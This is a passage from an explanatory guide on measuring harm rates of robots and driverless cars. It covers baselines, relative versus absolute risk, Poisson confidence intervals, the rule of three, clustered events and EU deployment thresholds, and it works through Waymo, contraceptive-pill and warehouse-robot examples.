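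A company can build its own baseline by using the same reporting form at the same site for several months before the robots arrive. A baseline taken only from an unusually bad year could make the robots look safer than they are. If a warehouse averages 10 injuries a year and buys robots after a year with 16, a return to 10 would look like a 38% improvement even if the robots had no effect. Monitoring a similar site that has no robots would help separate the robots' effect from chance and from other changes.

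For homes, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission estimates injuries involving products such as knives and ladders from a sample of hospital emergency departments. Time-use surveys estimate how long people spend cooking and cleaning. Dividing injuries by hours can give a crude hourly rate. To use invented numbers, if emergency departments treated 300,000 kitchen-knife injuries a year and people spent 60 billion hours preparing food, the rate would be 5 injuries per million hours.

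Such a rate would miss every cut treated at home, so comparing it with a robot log that includes minor cuts would be unfair. It would also cover all cooking, including meals prepared without a knife. There seem to be no national figures on how often per household task people break a glass, scald a child or drop something on a pet, so the home robot tests described earlier have no ready-made human rate to be compared with.

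Researchers could have people do the same tasks as the robots, with the same objects and the same definition of harm. This would work well for common accidents such as spills and breakages, but less well for serious injuries, which are too rare to measure this way and which nobody should provoke on purpose. People also tend to take more care when someone is watching, so households that log their own accidents for a few months might give a more realistic baseline, as long as they remember to record minor ones such as broken glasses.

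## Reporting relative and absolute risk

An analyst can describe the gap between an agent's harm rate and a baseline in several ways. Suppose household logs show that people break something in 2 of every 1,000 kitchen jobs, and a home robot doing the same jobs breaks something in 3.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rate ratio | 3 ÷ 2 | 1.5 |
| Percentage change | (1.5 − 1) × 100 | 50% more |
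| Rate difference | 3 − 2 | 1 more per 1,000 jobs |
| Number needed to harm | 1 ÷ 0.001 | 1,000 jobs |

The number needed to harm comes from medicine, where it means the number of patients who take a drug for each additional one who suffers a side effect. Here it means the robot causes one more breakage than people would for every 1,000 jobs. If the robot were safer than people, the same calculation would give the number of jobs per breakage avoided. MSD Manuals' *Balancing Treatment Benefits and Adverse Effects* points out that a ratio alone is not enough to calculate this number.

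A ratio doesn't show how common the harm is. Breakage rates of 3 and 2 per thousand jobs have a ratio of 1.5, and so do rates of 3 and 2 per million. In a home with 20 jobs a day, the robot's higher rate would mean about seven more breakages a year in the first case and one more in 137 years in the second.

A difference does show this, but its size depends on the exposure unit. If the robot and the people both do five jobs an hour, 1 more breakage per 1,000 jobs is the same as 5 more per 1,000 hours, while the ratio is 1.5 in both units. If they work at different speeds, the ratio changes too, as it did with robots A and B. The difference also depends on the baseline. A robot that always breaks 50% more than the people it replaces adds 1 breakage per 1,000 jobs in this home, but 4 in a home where people break 8.

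Percentage differences also depend on which outcome the analyst counts. The robot has 50% more breakages than people, but only 0.1% fewer jobs without a breakage (997 against 998 per 1,000). The absolute difference is 1 per 1,000 jobs for either outcome.

### The 1995 pill scare

In October 1995, the UK's Committee on Safety of Medicines warned that "third-generation" contraceptive pills doubled the risk of blood clots in the veins compared with the previous generation. Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer report in *Risk Communication* that the warning went out in 190,000 letters to doctors, pharmacists and health directors, and to the media. Many women stopped taking the pill.

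The risk of venous thromboembolism doubled with third generation oral contraceptives, from about 3 in 20,000 women to 6 in 20,000. Pregnancy raises the risk to 12 in 20,000. Medsafe's *The Risk of Venous Thromboembolism with Third Generation Oral Contraceptives* (1998) gives the rates from two of the studies behind the warning about these pills.

| Clots per 100,000 woman-years | World Health Organization study | UK general practice study |
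|---|---|---|
| Not taking the pill | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| Second-generation pill | 10.3 | 16 |
| Third-generation pill | 21 | 28 |
| Difference between the two pills | 10.7 | 12 |
| Rate ratio, adjusted for other risk factors | 2.5 | 2.2 |

On these figures, one additional clot occurred for every 8,300 to 9,300 years of use. Medsafe estimates 1 to 6 additional deaths per million users a year.

Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer report 26,000 additional conceptions and 13,600 additional abortions in the following year. They put the cost of the abortions at £46 million, but Gigerenzer's *Making sense of health statistics* (2009) gives £4–6 million. £46 million works out at £3,400 per abortion and £4–6 million at £300 to £440, so "£46 million" is probably a misprint of "£4–6 million".

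Del Bono, Francesconi and Best (2011), in *Health information and health outcomes*, compared pregnancies that began just before the warning with those that began just after. They estimate that over five months the warning raised conceptions by more than 7% and abortions by more than 9%, mostly among women under 25.

Gigerenzer argues that the panic wouldn't have happened if the committee and the media had reported the absolute increase in risk. That is plausible, but we can't confirm it from this episode, because no comparable group of women received the same warning in absolute terms. Some women might have stopped taking the pill after any official letter about blood clots.

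### How the format changes judgements

Cochrane's *Using different statistical formats for presenting health information* reviewed 35 experiments. People found a treatment more persuasive when they read its relative benefit instead of its absolute benefit, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation, although they understood the two formats about equally well. Health professionals were as susceptible as everyone else. None of the experiments measured what people did afterwards or involved policy makers, so the effect on a regulator's decision about robots is uncertain.

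I.M. Matters' *Risk framing alters perception of benefit; doctors just as prone as patients* (2011) describes an experiment in which relative figures raised the odds of a favourable judgement more than fourfold, while giving the proportion of patients who survived cut the odds by more than half. *Presenting the improved possibility for staying well might be better than talking* shows the same effect in family doctors. Asked to imagine themselves as a patient, 68% of the doctors in that study would take a drug described as halving their risk of cardiovascular death over ten years, but only 18% would take one whose identical benefit was described as raising their chance of avoiding such a death from 98% to 99%.

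Relative figures can also lead people to badly misjudge the size of a benefit. Breast-cancer screening lowers deaths from about five to four in every 1,000 women, which health pamphlets describe as a 20% or 25% reduction. Gigerenzer, Wegwarth and Feufel (2010), in *Misleading communication of risk*, report that 31% of 150 gynaecologists took a 25% reduction to mean that 25 or 250 fewer women in every 1,000 would die. In a survey of about 5,000 women in nine European countries, 92% overestimated the benefit at least tenfold or didn't know.

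Someone who understands relative and absolute formats can mix them to suit an argument. Gaissmaier, Anderson and Schulkin (2014), in *How Do Physicians Provide Statistical Information about Antidepressants to Hypothetical Patients?*, gave 142 obstetrician-gynaecologists the figures for an antidepressant that raised the chance of improving from 26% to 45% and the chance of sexual problems from 5.5% to 11.4%. The doctors chose which figures to show to two imaginary patients, one whom the drug would suit and one whom it wouldn't. About 39% chose different figures for the two. These doctors tended to give the first patient the benefit as a relative change (74%) and the side effects as absolute changes (5.9 percentage points for sexual problems), and to do the reverse for the second.

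A robot supplier could do the same. If a robot lowers breakages from 20 to 10 per 10,000 jobs but raises burns from 1 to 2, the supplier could advertise "50% fewer breakages" and mention "one more burn per 10,000 jobs" in the small print. A critic could write "burns double". If the report gives both changes as absolute differences, a buyer can see that the robot prevents ten breakages for each burn it adds and decide whether that is worth it.

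Absolute figures don't guarantee understanding either. Nadanovsky, Oliveira and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized trial of dentists’ understanding*, told 101 dentists that 4 in 100 untreated patients would lose several teeth, then described one treatment that would prevent this for one of those four patients and another that would prevent it for two. Only 31% of the dentists who read absolute numbers worked out both benefits, compared with 25% of those who read percentage reductions. More of the percentage group greatly overestimated the benefit (69% against 45%), but the two groups were about equally willing to recommend the better treatment. Many dentists in the absolute group answered that 97 or 98 patients in 100 would benefit, because they credited the treatment with every patient who kept their teeth. An operator should therefore print the difference between two rates instead of leaving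 readers to subtract one from the other.

The number needed to harm is probably best kept for technical readers, because Cochrane found that people understood its medical counterpart, the number needed to treat, less well than either of the other formats.

Medical guidelines now favour reporting both relative and absolute risk. CONSORT, the main checklist for reporting clinical trials, recommends giving both for yes-or-no outcomes. STROBE, its counterpart for observational studies, recommends that researchers consider converting relative risks into absolute ones over a meaningful period. For patient materials, PIF, a UK body for producers of health information, advises against giving a relative risk alone and recommends a constant denominator, so that readers compare 1 in 100 with 2 in 100 rather than with 1 in 50. EMA's *Benefits of combined hormonal contraceptives (CHCs) continue to outweigh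 risks* (2014) follows this approach for the pill, listing 5–7 clots a year per 10,000 women on the older pills and 9–12 on the third-generation ones.

### Ratios and differences in five cities

Subtracting the Waymo crash rate from the human rate in the earlier table gives the rate difference for each city. In San Francisco, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles and Waymo has 0.67, a difference of 6.04. In Phoenix, the rates are 1.95 and 0.56, a difference of 1.39.

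| Injury crashes | Reduction | Fewer per million miles | Miles per crash avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 90% | 6.04 | 166,000 |
| Atlanta | 87% | 5.63 | 178,000 |
| Austin | 84% | 2.73 | 366,000 |
| Phoenix | 71% | 1.39 | 719,000 |
| Los Angeles | 65% | 1.63 | 613,000 |

Waymo reduces injury crashes by a larger percentage in Phoenix than in Los Angeles, but it avoids more injury crashes per mile in Los Angeles because human drivers crash more often there.

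A regulator who wants to prevent as many injuries as possible with the next 10 million miles needs the difference in crash rates. Driving those miles would prevent about 60 injury crashes in San Francisco or 14 in Phoenix, if the new miles resembled the old ones and replaced human driving. The difference is also useful to someone in Phoenix choosing between driving and taking a Waymo. For a 10-mile trip, it is about 14 injury crashes per million trips, which is real but small enough that the person might reasonably choose based on the fare.

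The ratio shows whether the car does better than local drivers and by what factor. An insurer doesn't need this comparison to set a premium, because expected claims depend on the car's own rate. That rate is slightly lower in Phoenix (0.56) than in San Francisco (0.67), even though the percentage reduction is smaller in Phoenix.

Engineers deciding what to work on should look at the crashes that remain. Waymo lists injury crashes by type, alongside the number human drivers would have had over the same distance.

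| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Fewer crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | 96% | 389 |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% | 81 |
| Single-vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% | 70 |

Of the three crash types, single-vehicle crashes show the largest percentage reduction but the smallest number avoided. Front-to-rear crashes show by far the smallest percentage reduction, and the 88 that remain leave the most room for improvement, at least where the Waymo car can influence whether someone runs into it.

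### Whether ratios carry over to new places

Defenders of ratios reply that a ratio often carries over from one population to another when the absolute difference does not. *A methodological survey of the analysis, reporting and interpretation of Absolute Risk* notes that empirical evidence supports this on average.

The pill is a good test because researchers kept measuring its clot risk. Del Bono and colleagues write that later evidence disproved the 1995 clot studies, but *Combined hormonal contraceptives and venous thromboembolism* (2014), from the UK medicines regulator, still puts the ratio of newer-pill to older-pill risk at 1.5 to 2.0. The rates had risen to 5–7 clots per 10,000 women a year on the older pills and 9–12 on the newer ones. The regulator attributes the rise to better diagnosis and reporting and to more obesity. The difference had therefore grown from about 1 per 10,000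 to 4 or 5. Doubling the new rate for older pills would have predicted 10–14 clots on the newer pills, close to the actual figure, while adding the old difference would have predicted only 6–8.

Ratios fit Waymo's data less well. The next table shows three predictions of Waymo's injury-crash rate in each of four cities, all based on its record in Phoenix. The first method multiplies the local human rate by the Phoenix ratio of 0.287, the second subtracts the Phoenix difference of 1.39 from the local human rate, and the third uses Waymo's Phoenix rate of 0.56 for every city.

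| Injury crashes per million miles | Actual | Same ratio | Same difference | Same Waymo rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 1.93 | 5.32 | 0.56 |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 0.72 | 1.10 | 0.56 |
| Austin | 0.52 | 0.93 | 1.86 | 0.56 |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 1.85 | 5.05 | 0.56 |

The ratio predicts crash rates better than the difference in every city, so its defenders are partly right. Applying San Francisco's difference to Phoenix would even give a negative crash rate. But the ratio predicts nearly three times the actual rate in San Francisco, and ignoring human drivers altogether gives better predictions than the ratio in three of the four cities.

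One possible reason is that the mix of crashes differs between cities. If 70% of human drivers' injury crashes in a city were intersection crashes and 30% were front-to-rear, the reductions above would combine to an overall reduction of 82%. If the proportions were swapped, the same car would achieve a 62% reduction. Police may also record crashes more completely in some cities than in others, which would change the human rate, and so the ratio, without affecting Waymo's own rate.

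A company entering a city with unusually safe drivers should be wary of quoting its percentage reduction from another city. If human drivers there had 1 injury crash per million miles and Waymo kept its Phoenix rate of 0.56, the reduction would be 44%, not 71%.

### Miles per crash and crashes per mile

Companies sometimes invert a crash rate and report miles per crash. The two forms contain the same information, but equal increases in miles per crash can represent very different improvements in safety. Waymo quotes an example of this from the RAVE checklist.

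| | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| Miles per crash, baseline | 750,000 | 250,000 |
| Miles per crash, driverless car | 1,000,000 | 500,000 |
| Gain in miles per crash | 250,000 | 250,000 |
| Crashes per million miles, baseline | 1.33 | 4 |
| Crashes per million miles, driverless car | 1 | 2 |
| Reduction in crash rate | 25% | 50% |

Over a million miles, the first system avoids a third of a crash and the second avoids two crashes, six times as many, even though their gains in miles are equal. Waymo compares this to miles per gallon, where the same gain saves much more fuel in an inefficient car than in an efficient one.

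Miles per crash is also awkward to average. Suppose a fleet drives a million miles in each of two cities and has one crash in the first and four in the second. The simple average of the two cities' figures, 1,000,000 and 250,000, is 625,000 miles per crash, but the fleet had five crashes in two million miles, or one per 400,000. If it had no crashes, miles per crash would be undefined, while the crash rate would be zero.

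Hours between injuries, a figure that the maker of a warehouse robot might advertise, has the same faults. So does the number needed to harm, which is also a reciprocal.

### Trials and robots with unequal running times

Reports of clinical trials often give the cumulative incidence of a side effect, the proportion of patients who had it at least once. Some also give an exposure-adjusted rate, a person-time rate that usually counts each patient's time only up to the first event. When side effects are rare and both groups stay in the trial equally long, the two measures give nearly the same ratio between the groups. The ratios can differ when one group leaves early, for example because patients on a placebo aren't getting better.

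| | Drug | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Patients with the side effect | 60 | 40 |
| Person-years at risk | 1,000 | 500 |
| Proportion with the side effect | 6% | 4% |
| Rate per 100 person-years | 6 | 8 |

The drug looks 50% worse than the placebo by proportion and 25% better by rate. If the risk is steady, the rate is fairer, because the placebo group had only half as long to develop the side effect. If the side effect nearly always appears in the first month, before anyone leaves, the proportion is fairer, because the drug group's later months add time but few cases, which lowers its rate. Clots on the pill partly follow this second pattern. *Ischemic Stroke in Women* notes that the risk with third-generation pills is higher early in use.

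Robots might have a similar early period of higher risk while staff get used to them. Suppose two fleets each have 100 identical robots, and the first fleet runs for 500 hours per robot while the second runs for 2,000. Both fleets have 10 injuries in the first 500 hours per robot, and the second has 5 more in each further 500 hours per robot.

The short-running fleet has 10 injuries in 50,000 robot-hours, or 0.2 per 1,000 hours. The long-running fleet has 25 in 200,000, or 0.125 per 1,000 hours. The short-running fleet looks 60% worse per hour but has 60% fewer injuries per robot. Comparing only the first 500 hours of each robot's service gives the right answer, 10 injuries in each fleet. To make this comparison, an operator has to log each robot's hours since installation, not just the fleet's total.

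### A model reporting line

An operator can report the essential figures in a few sentences. This invented example compares driverless forklifts with the human-driven ones they replaced, and counts injuries that needed at least first aid. The 95% intervals show roughly which true values are compatible with the data.

> There were 12 injuries in 60,000 working hours with driverless forklifts, or 0.20 per 1,000 hours (95% interval 0.10 to 0.35). The baseline is driven forklifts at the same site in the previous year, with 30 injuries in 100,000 working hours, or 0.30 per 1,000 hours. The rate ratio is 0.67 (0.3 to 1.3), and the rate difference is 0.10 fewer injuries per 1,000 hours (0.26 fewer to 0.06 more).

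The supplier could advertise this in its brochure as "33% fewer injuries". The full line shows a buyer that the reduction is about one injury per 10,000 hours, and that the driverless forklifts could be up to about 30% more dangerous than the old ones.

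## Estimating a rate from few events

The intervals in that reporting line come from the Poisson model, which assumes that harm events happen one at a time, independently and at a steady rate. Earlier, the model predicted a count from a known risk, but an analyst with an injury log starts with the count and has to work out which true rates could plausibly have produced it.

Robot A had 12 harm events in 1,000 hours. Its exact 95% interval starts at the average that would produce 12 or more events only 2.5% of the time, and ends at the average that would produce 12 or fewer only 2.5% of the time. For x events, a spreadsheet can find both limits from the chi-squared distribution:

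lower limit = ½ × χ²(0.025; 2x)

upper limit = ½ × χ²(0.975; 2x + 2)

The first number in each bracket is a probability and the second is the degrees of freedom. A's 12 events are compatible with a true rate of about 6.2 to 21.0 per 1,000 hours, and B's 6 events are compatible with a rate of about 2.2 to 13.1.

Two rates can differ even if their intervals overlap, so it is better to test the difference directly. A and B ran for the same number of hours, so if they were equally dangerous per hour, each of the 18 events would be as likely to be A's as B's. A split at least as uneven as 12 to 6 would then occur about 24% of the time (p = 0.24), so the difference between the hourly rates could easily be chance. If both robots kept up their observed rates for 3,000 hours, the split would be 36 to 18, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 2% of the time.

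Published comparisons can be based on even fewer events. In Austin, Teoh and colleagues counted two Waymo crashes, compared with the 1.93 expected for average drivers. The exact interval for two events is 0.24 to 7.2, so Waymo's true rate there could be from about an eighth of the human rate to 3.7 times it.

### Why a bigger denominator adds no evidence

A's manufacturer could advertise that the robot's record covers 1.2 million actions. Its rate is then 10 events per million actions, with an interval of 5.2 to 17.5. The upper limit is 1.75 times the estimate, as it was per hour, because the relative uncertainty depends on the number of events, which is still 12.

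| Harm events | 95% interval, as a multiple of the estimated rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 |
| 3 | 0.2 to 2.9 |
| 12 | 0.5 to 1.75 |
| 100 | 0.8 to 1.2 |

Making the interval half as wide takes roughly four times as many events.

A very large baseline adds little precision to a comparison when the agent has had few events. Waymo's driverless cars had 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles, 71% fewer than human drivers would have had. The interval around the 71% is almost the same whether the human record covers 100 million miles or many billions, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 34 crashes. Similarly, a warehouse with three robot injuries would gain little by adding another ten years of forklift records to its baseline.

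A big enough difference can still be clear from a few events. Waymo's cars had about 3 crashes with a serious injury or worse, where human drivers would have had about 58. Even the upper limit for 3 events, 8.8, is 85% below 58.

The choice of unit can affect whether two robots differ by more than chance, because it changes the ratio between their rates.

| Unit | A's rate ÷ B's rate | 95% interval | p |
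|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | 2 | 0.7 to 6.5 | 0.24 |
| Tasks | 0.4 | 0.14 to 1.3 | 0.13 |
| Actions | 4 | 1.4 to 13 | 0.008 |
| Person-present hours | 6 | 2.1 to 19 | 0.0005 |

The same 18 events are weak evidence that A is more dangerous per hour, but strong evidence that it is more dangerous per hour near people. The estimates in all four rows are equally imprecise, with an upper limit about nine times the lower limit, but a ratio of 6 is much further from 1 than a ratio of 2. An analyst should therefore choose the unit before looking at the results, to avoid being tempted to pick the one that gives the smallest p.

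### When nothing has happened

If the expected number of events is λ, the chance of seeing none is e^(−λ). This chance is 5% when λ = −ln(0.05), or almost exactly 3. An average above 3 would therefore have produced at least one event more than 95% of the time, so

upper 95% limit = 3 ÷ exposure

By the rule of three, a robot with no injuries in 1,000 hours could have a true rate of up to 3 injuries per 1,000 hours, half of B's measured rate.

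When none of a small number n of test runs causes harm, the exact 95% upper limit on the rate of harm is the value of p for which (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For each of the four models with no harmful runs in 13 physical RoboRisk tasks under the *LEASH* safety layer, the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/13), or 20.6%. The rule of three, an approximation for large n, gives 23%. Lowering the exact limit to 1% would take 299 runs without harm.

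GPT-6 Astra had two harmful runs in 13 without the layer and none in 13 with it. If the layer had no effect, both harmful runs would still fall in the group without it about one time in four. The simulated results, with 31 harmful runs without the layer and none with it, are much stronger evidence that the layer works.

Zero events can also make a percentage reduction look more certain than it is. Waymo reports 100% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse in three cities. Multiplying its miles in each city by the human rate of such crashes there gives the number human drivers would have had over the same distance.

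| City | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Upper 95% limit for Waymo's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 10.1 | 0 | 70% below human rate |
| Austin | 3.6 | 0 | 16% below human rate |
| Atlanta | 1.9 | 0 | 58% above human rate |

The Los Angeles figure is good evidence of a large reduction. In Atlanta, drivers with the average human crash rate would have had no such crashes over the same distance about 15% of the time.

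### How much exposure a claim needs

Turning the rule of three around gives the amount of exposure needed to support a claim:

exposure needed with no events = 3 ÷ claimed rate

To show with 95% confidence that a robot stays below the European Union's guideline figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, an operator would need 30 million hours without a death. With 1,000 robots working 10 hours a day, that would take more than eight years. A test plan that allowed for one death would require about 47 million hours, and one that allowed for two would require about 63 million.

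Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, describe the same formula in ISO 21448, a standard on hazards that arise in cars even when no part is broken. They warn that if an event occurs during a test designed to have none, the manufacturer can't just extend the test until the numbers look better, and may have to modify the system and start again. Repeating the test can also mislead, because a system just above the limit has a 5% chance of passing each time by luck. A supplier that ran ten tests without really improving the system would have a 40% chance of passing at least once.

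Good systems often fail a test that allows no events. A robot with half the permitted death rate would complete the 30 million hours without a death only 22% of the time. To have a 95% chance of passing, its true rate would have to be about 1/58 of the permitted rate.

In the 2016 RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they were safe. By then, Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode.

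| Miles needed, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| To show a rate no higher than this, with no events | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| To estimate this rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| To show a rate 20% lower, with an 80% chance of success | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

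Estimating a rate to within 20% takes (1.96 ÷ 0.2)², or 96 events, and human drivers cause 96 deaths every 8.8 billion miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 400 years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers couldn't prove safety by test driving alone. They treated each death as independent, although one crash can kill several people, so their estimates of the miles needed to measure death rates are probably a little low.

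Driverless fleets are now far larger than the one in RAND's example. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) reports that Waymo passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and 200 million in February 2026, and that it accounted for about half of US autonomous miles as of May 2025. By March 2026, Waymo was adding more than 4 million miles a week (Waymo, 2026). Its 271.3 million miles through June 2026 exceed every figure in the table for injuries and crashes.

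Fatal crashes are still too rare to compare. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to detect a significant difference in them, so it doesn't report them separately. Its mileage is close to RAND's 275 million miles, but that figure applies only if nobody has died. At 4 million miles a week, driving 11 billion miles would take more than 50 years.

But the figure of 11 billion miles is for cars that are only 20% safer than people. If their true death rate were 80% lower, they would have an 87% chance of showing that they were safer than people within about 580 million miles, according to an exact Poisson calculation. Waymo could reach that total in about a year and a half at its March pace.

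### Events that come in clusters

All these calculations assume independent events, which is often wrong for robots. The 276 simulated RoboRisk runs, for example, consist of 92 tasks repeated with three random seeds, the numbers that determine the chance details of a run. A model that carries a cup over a laptop once will probably do it again in the same scene. An approximate correction is

effective number of runs = total runs ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

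where m is the number of runs per task and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same task. With three runs per task, the 276 runs are worth 276 independent ones if ρ is 0, 138 if it is 0.5, and only 92 if it is 1. For Astra, with no harmful simulated runs under the safety layer, the upper limit is 1.1% if all the runs were independent and 3.2% if the three seeds always gave the same result. *LEASH* averages the seeds within each task before averaging across tasks, which treats the tasks equally but doesn't create more of them. For a more precise estimate, it would be better to add new tasks than more seeds.

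Counting actions can exaggerate the amount of evidence much more. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) gives an invented log in which a driverless car's safety monitor makes six consecutive decisions as the car approaches an object. At the speeds in the log, the six decisions take about half a second. It would make little sense to count them as six independent successes or failures, and Salako and Muhammad acknowledge that independence is at best an approximation.

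Harm events also cluster by site. Suppose ten warehouses run the same robot for equal hours and record 12 injuries, with seven at one warehouse, one at each of five others, and none at the remaining four. If the injuries were independent and every site equally dangerous, the variance of the ten counts would be close to their mean of 1.2. It is 4.4, about 3.7 times as large. The 12 injuries therefore provide roughly as much information about the average site as three independent ones would. The operator should investigate the worst warehouse, which may have a blind corner or a wet floor, and collect data from more sites before predicting the rate at a new one.

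Users can have the same effect. A toddler who likes to chase the robot might account for most of the bumps in a trial with 20 families. If the operator treats those bumps as independent, the interval will be too narrow for predicting what happens in other homes. A simple remedy is to repeatedly draw whole households at random from the data, with replacement, and see how much the recalculated rate varies.

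A software update can give every robot in a fleet the same fault. If an update stops robots from recognising people in wheelchairs, all 1,000 robots will have that fault on the same day. Running more robots will reveal the problem sooner, but a long record without injuries before the update is weak evidence about what will happen after it.

A few failures can sometimes help show that events aren't clustered. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes a case in which isolated failures, followed by a long run of successes, allow confidence in a driverless car's reliability to approach certainty. If the failures were strongly linked, more should have appeared by then.

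### Pooling software versions

Waymo combines driverless miles from all its software releases because splitting them would leave too few events in each group. This is reasonable for measuring how many crashes the service has avoided so far, but less useful for deciding whether the newest release is safe. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that tests supporting a reliability claim must be run on the same software version that the claim covers.

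Suppose a company drives 4 million miles a week and replaces its software every six weeks. At Waymo's average crash rates, each version would average about 16 injury crashes over its 24 million miles, enough for the company to notice if the rate doubled. Each version would average only about 0.3 crashes with a serious injury or worse, so the company would probably not notice if that rate doubled.

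An operator can pool data from different versions more safely if the changes between them are small and the harm rate has stayed steady. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, instead fitted trends to 51 months of Waymo test data to account for repeated updates. Their data recorded how often human drivers took over, and a fall in takeovers doesn't guarantee that the next update will be an improvement. It seems best to report the pooled rate alongside the current version's rate, even if the current version's rate has a very wide interval.

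### Near misses and other surrogate events

A surrogate event is a more common event that stands in for a rare harm. Near misses are the obvious example. The analyst estimates how often they occur and multiplies by the chance that one leads to harm:

harm rate = surrogate events per hour × P(harm | surrogate event)

If a robot has 400 near misses in 10,000 hours and 1 in 1,000 near misses leads to an injury, the estimate is 0.4 injuries per 10,000 hours. The 400 near misses give a precise near-miss rate, but the 1 in 1,000 figure has to come from a record that includes injuries. If that figure is based on three injuries in 3,000 near misses, the final estimate is about as uncertain as any other estimate based on three events.

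A software update can also change the chance that a near miss leads to an injury. Suppose an update halves the near misses to 200, mostly by removing harmless ones, and 1 in 400 of those that remain leads to an injury. The injury rate rises to 0.5 per 10,000 hours, but an operator still using the old probability of 1 in 1,000 would report a fall to 0.2. Betschinske and colleagues found no established way to correct a probability taken from an earlier system.

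The log also needs to record the type of each failure. Four wrong decisions in 50,000 could be four needless stops or four people the robot failed to notice. Salako and Muhammad show that if the log doesn't distinguish such cases, even an analyst who tries to be cautious can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

### Simulation

A simulator can replay rare dangers thousands of times without hurting anyone. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways to turn the results into a rate. A manufacturer can test many variations of each scenario and weight them by how often they occur on real roads. It can also run one software version against complete logs of earlier trips, which avoids mixing results from different software versions and reveals near misses.

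Both methods depend on how realistic the simulation is. In a replay, a pedestrian who stepped back from the old car may have no reason to do so if the new one brakes earlier, so the replay needs an assumption about what the pedestrian would do. Rare situations missing from the scenarios get a weight of zero, however dangerous they are.

Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its own software replacing a driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. This is useful evidence that the software can prevent deaths, but crashes involving human drivers can't include those that only a driverless car would cause.

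### Splitting a rare failure into parts

Suppose a robot hits someone only if its camera and its laser scanner both miss them. If each misses one person in 10,000 and the misses are independent, both will miss the same person once in 100 million approaches. Testing the combined failure directly would take about 300 million approaches without a double miss, but testing each sensor separately would take about 30,000. Ciuffo and colleagues accept this kind of argument if the system's design supports some degree of independence.

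The saving depends almost entirely on that independence. If 1% of the people the camera misses are also invisible to the scanner, perhaps because dust covers both sensors, both will miss someone about once in a million approaches, which is 100 times the calculated rate. Separate tests of the camera and scanner wouldn't reveal the problem, so engineers need to test them together in dust, glare and other conditions that could affect both.

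### Bayesian priors

Bayesian methods combine test results with a prior, a statement of what the analyst believed about the harm rate before the test. A strong prior can greatly reduce the exposure needed, but it is difficult to justify, especially if the person who chooses it has an interest in selling the robot.

Conservative Bayesian inference, which Zhao and colleagues apply to driverless cars, asks for only a limited belief and then assumes the least favourable prior that fits it. Suppose engineers are 90% sure that a robot's death rate is no higher than a tenth of the 10⁻⁷ limit. In the worst case, it is exactly a tenth of the limit with 90% probability, and just above the limit with 10% probability. After n hours without a death,

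confidence = 0.9e^(−n × 10⁻⁸) ÷ (0.9e^(−n × 10⁻⁸) + 0.1e^(−n × 10⁻⁷))

This reaches 95% after about 8.3 million hours, compared with 30 million without a prior. If the engineers were only 50% sure, it would take about 33 million hours, slightly more than with no prior. If they were already 95% sure, they wouldn't need to test at all, so the amount of testing required depends heavily on the prior.

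The 90% could reasonably be based on the record of many similar robots from the same design process, including the ones that failed, but not on the supplier's confidence alone. An operator who uses a prior should publish the result with and without it, so that a buyer who doubts the 90% can see how much evidence came from the robot's own hours.

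## Setting a deployment threshold

A deployment threshold is a harm rate, or set of rates, that an operator must show a system stays below before releasing it or adding more machines. Which system passes can depend on the unit of exposure. If a regulator allowed 10 injuries per 1,000 hours, robot B would pass with 6 and robot A would fail with 12. If the regulator instead allowed 3 injuries per 10,000 tasks, A would pass with 2 and B would fail with 5.

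### The European criterion

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the rules for approving driverless vehicles in the EU. Under the main text, manufacturers define their own acceptance criteria, taking account of accident data, careful human driving and the state of the technology. The suggested criterion for putting vehicles on the market, given in a footnote as "indicative", is 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one per 10 million hours. It is based on accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. A manufacturer may use another metric if it can show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk.

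Ciuffo and colleagues confirm in their voluntary guidance for the Commission that the regulation prescribes no metric. Their alternatives include deaths per kilometre or per trip, injury rates, collision rates and the energy of impacts. They read the footnote as counting every road user killed, but only the vehicle's own hours. A bus with 40 passengers therefore has the same limit as a taxi with one, although a passenger death every 10 million hours would be a much smaller risk to each person on the bus than to the taxi passenger.

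The regulation also defines unreasonable risk as a higher risk than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. This definition can conflict with the footnote. Suppose human-driven buses on some route cause 5 deaths per 100 million hours. A driverless shuttle that caused 8 would be within the footnote's figure of 10 but would still pose an unreasonable risk under this definition. Ciuffo and colleagues compare shuttles with buses and robotaxis with taxis, and acknowledge that the footnote's single figure doesn't reflect such differences. The figure also doesn't separate careful drivers from the rest, so they suggest that a manufacturer could set itself a stricter limit.

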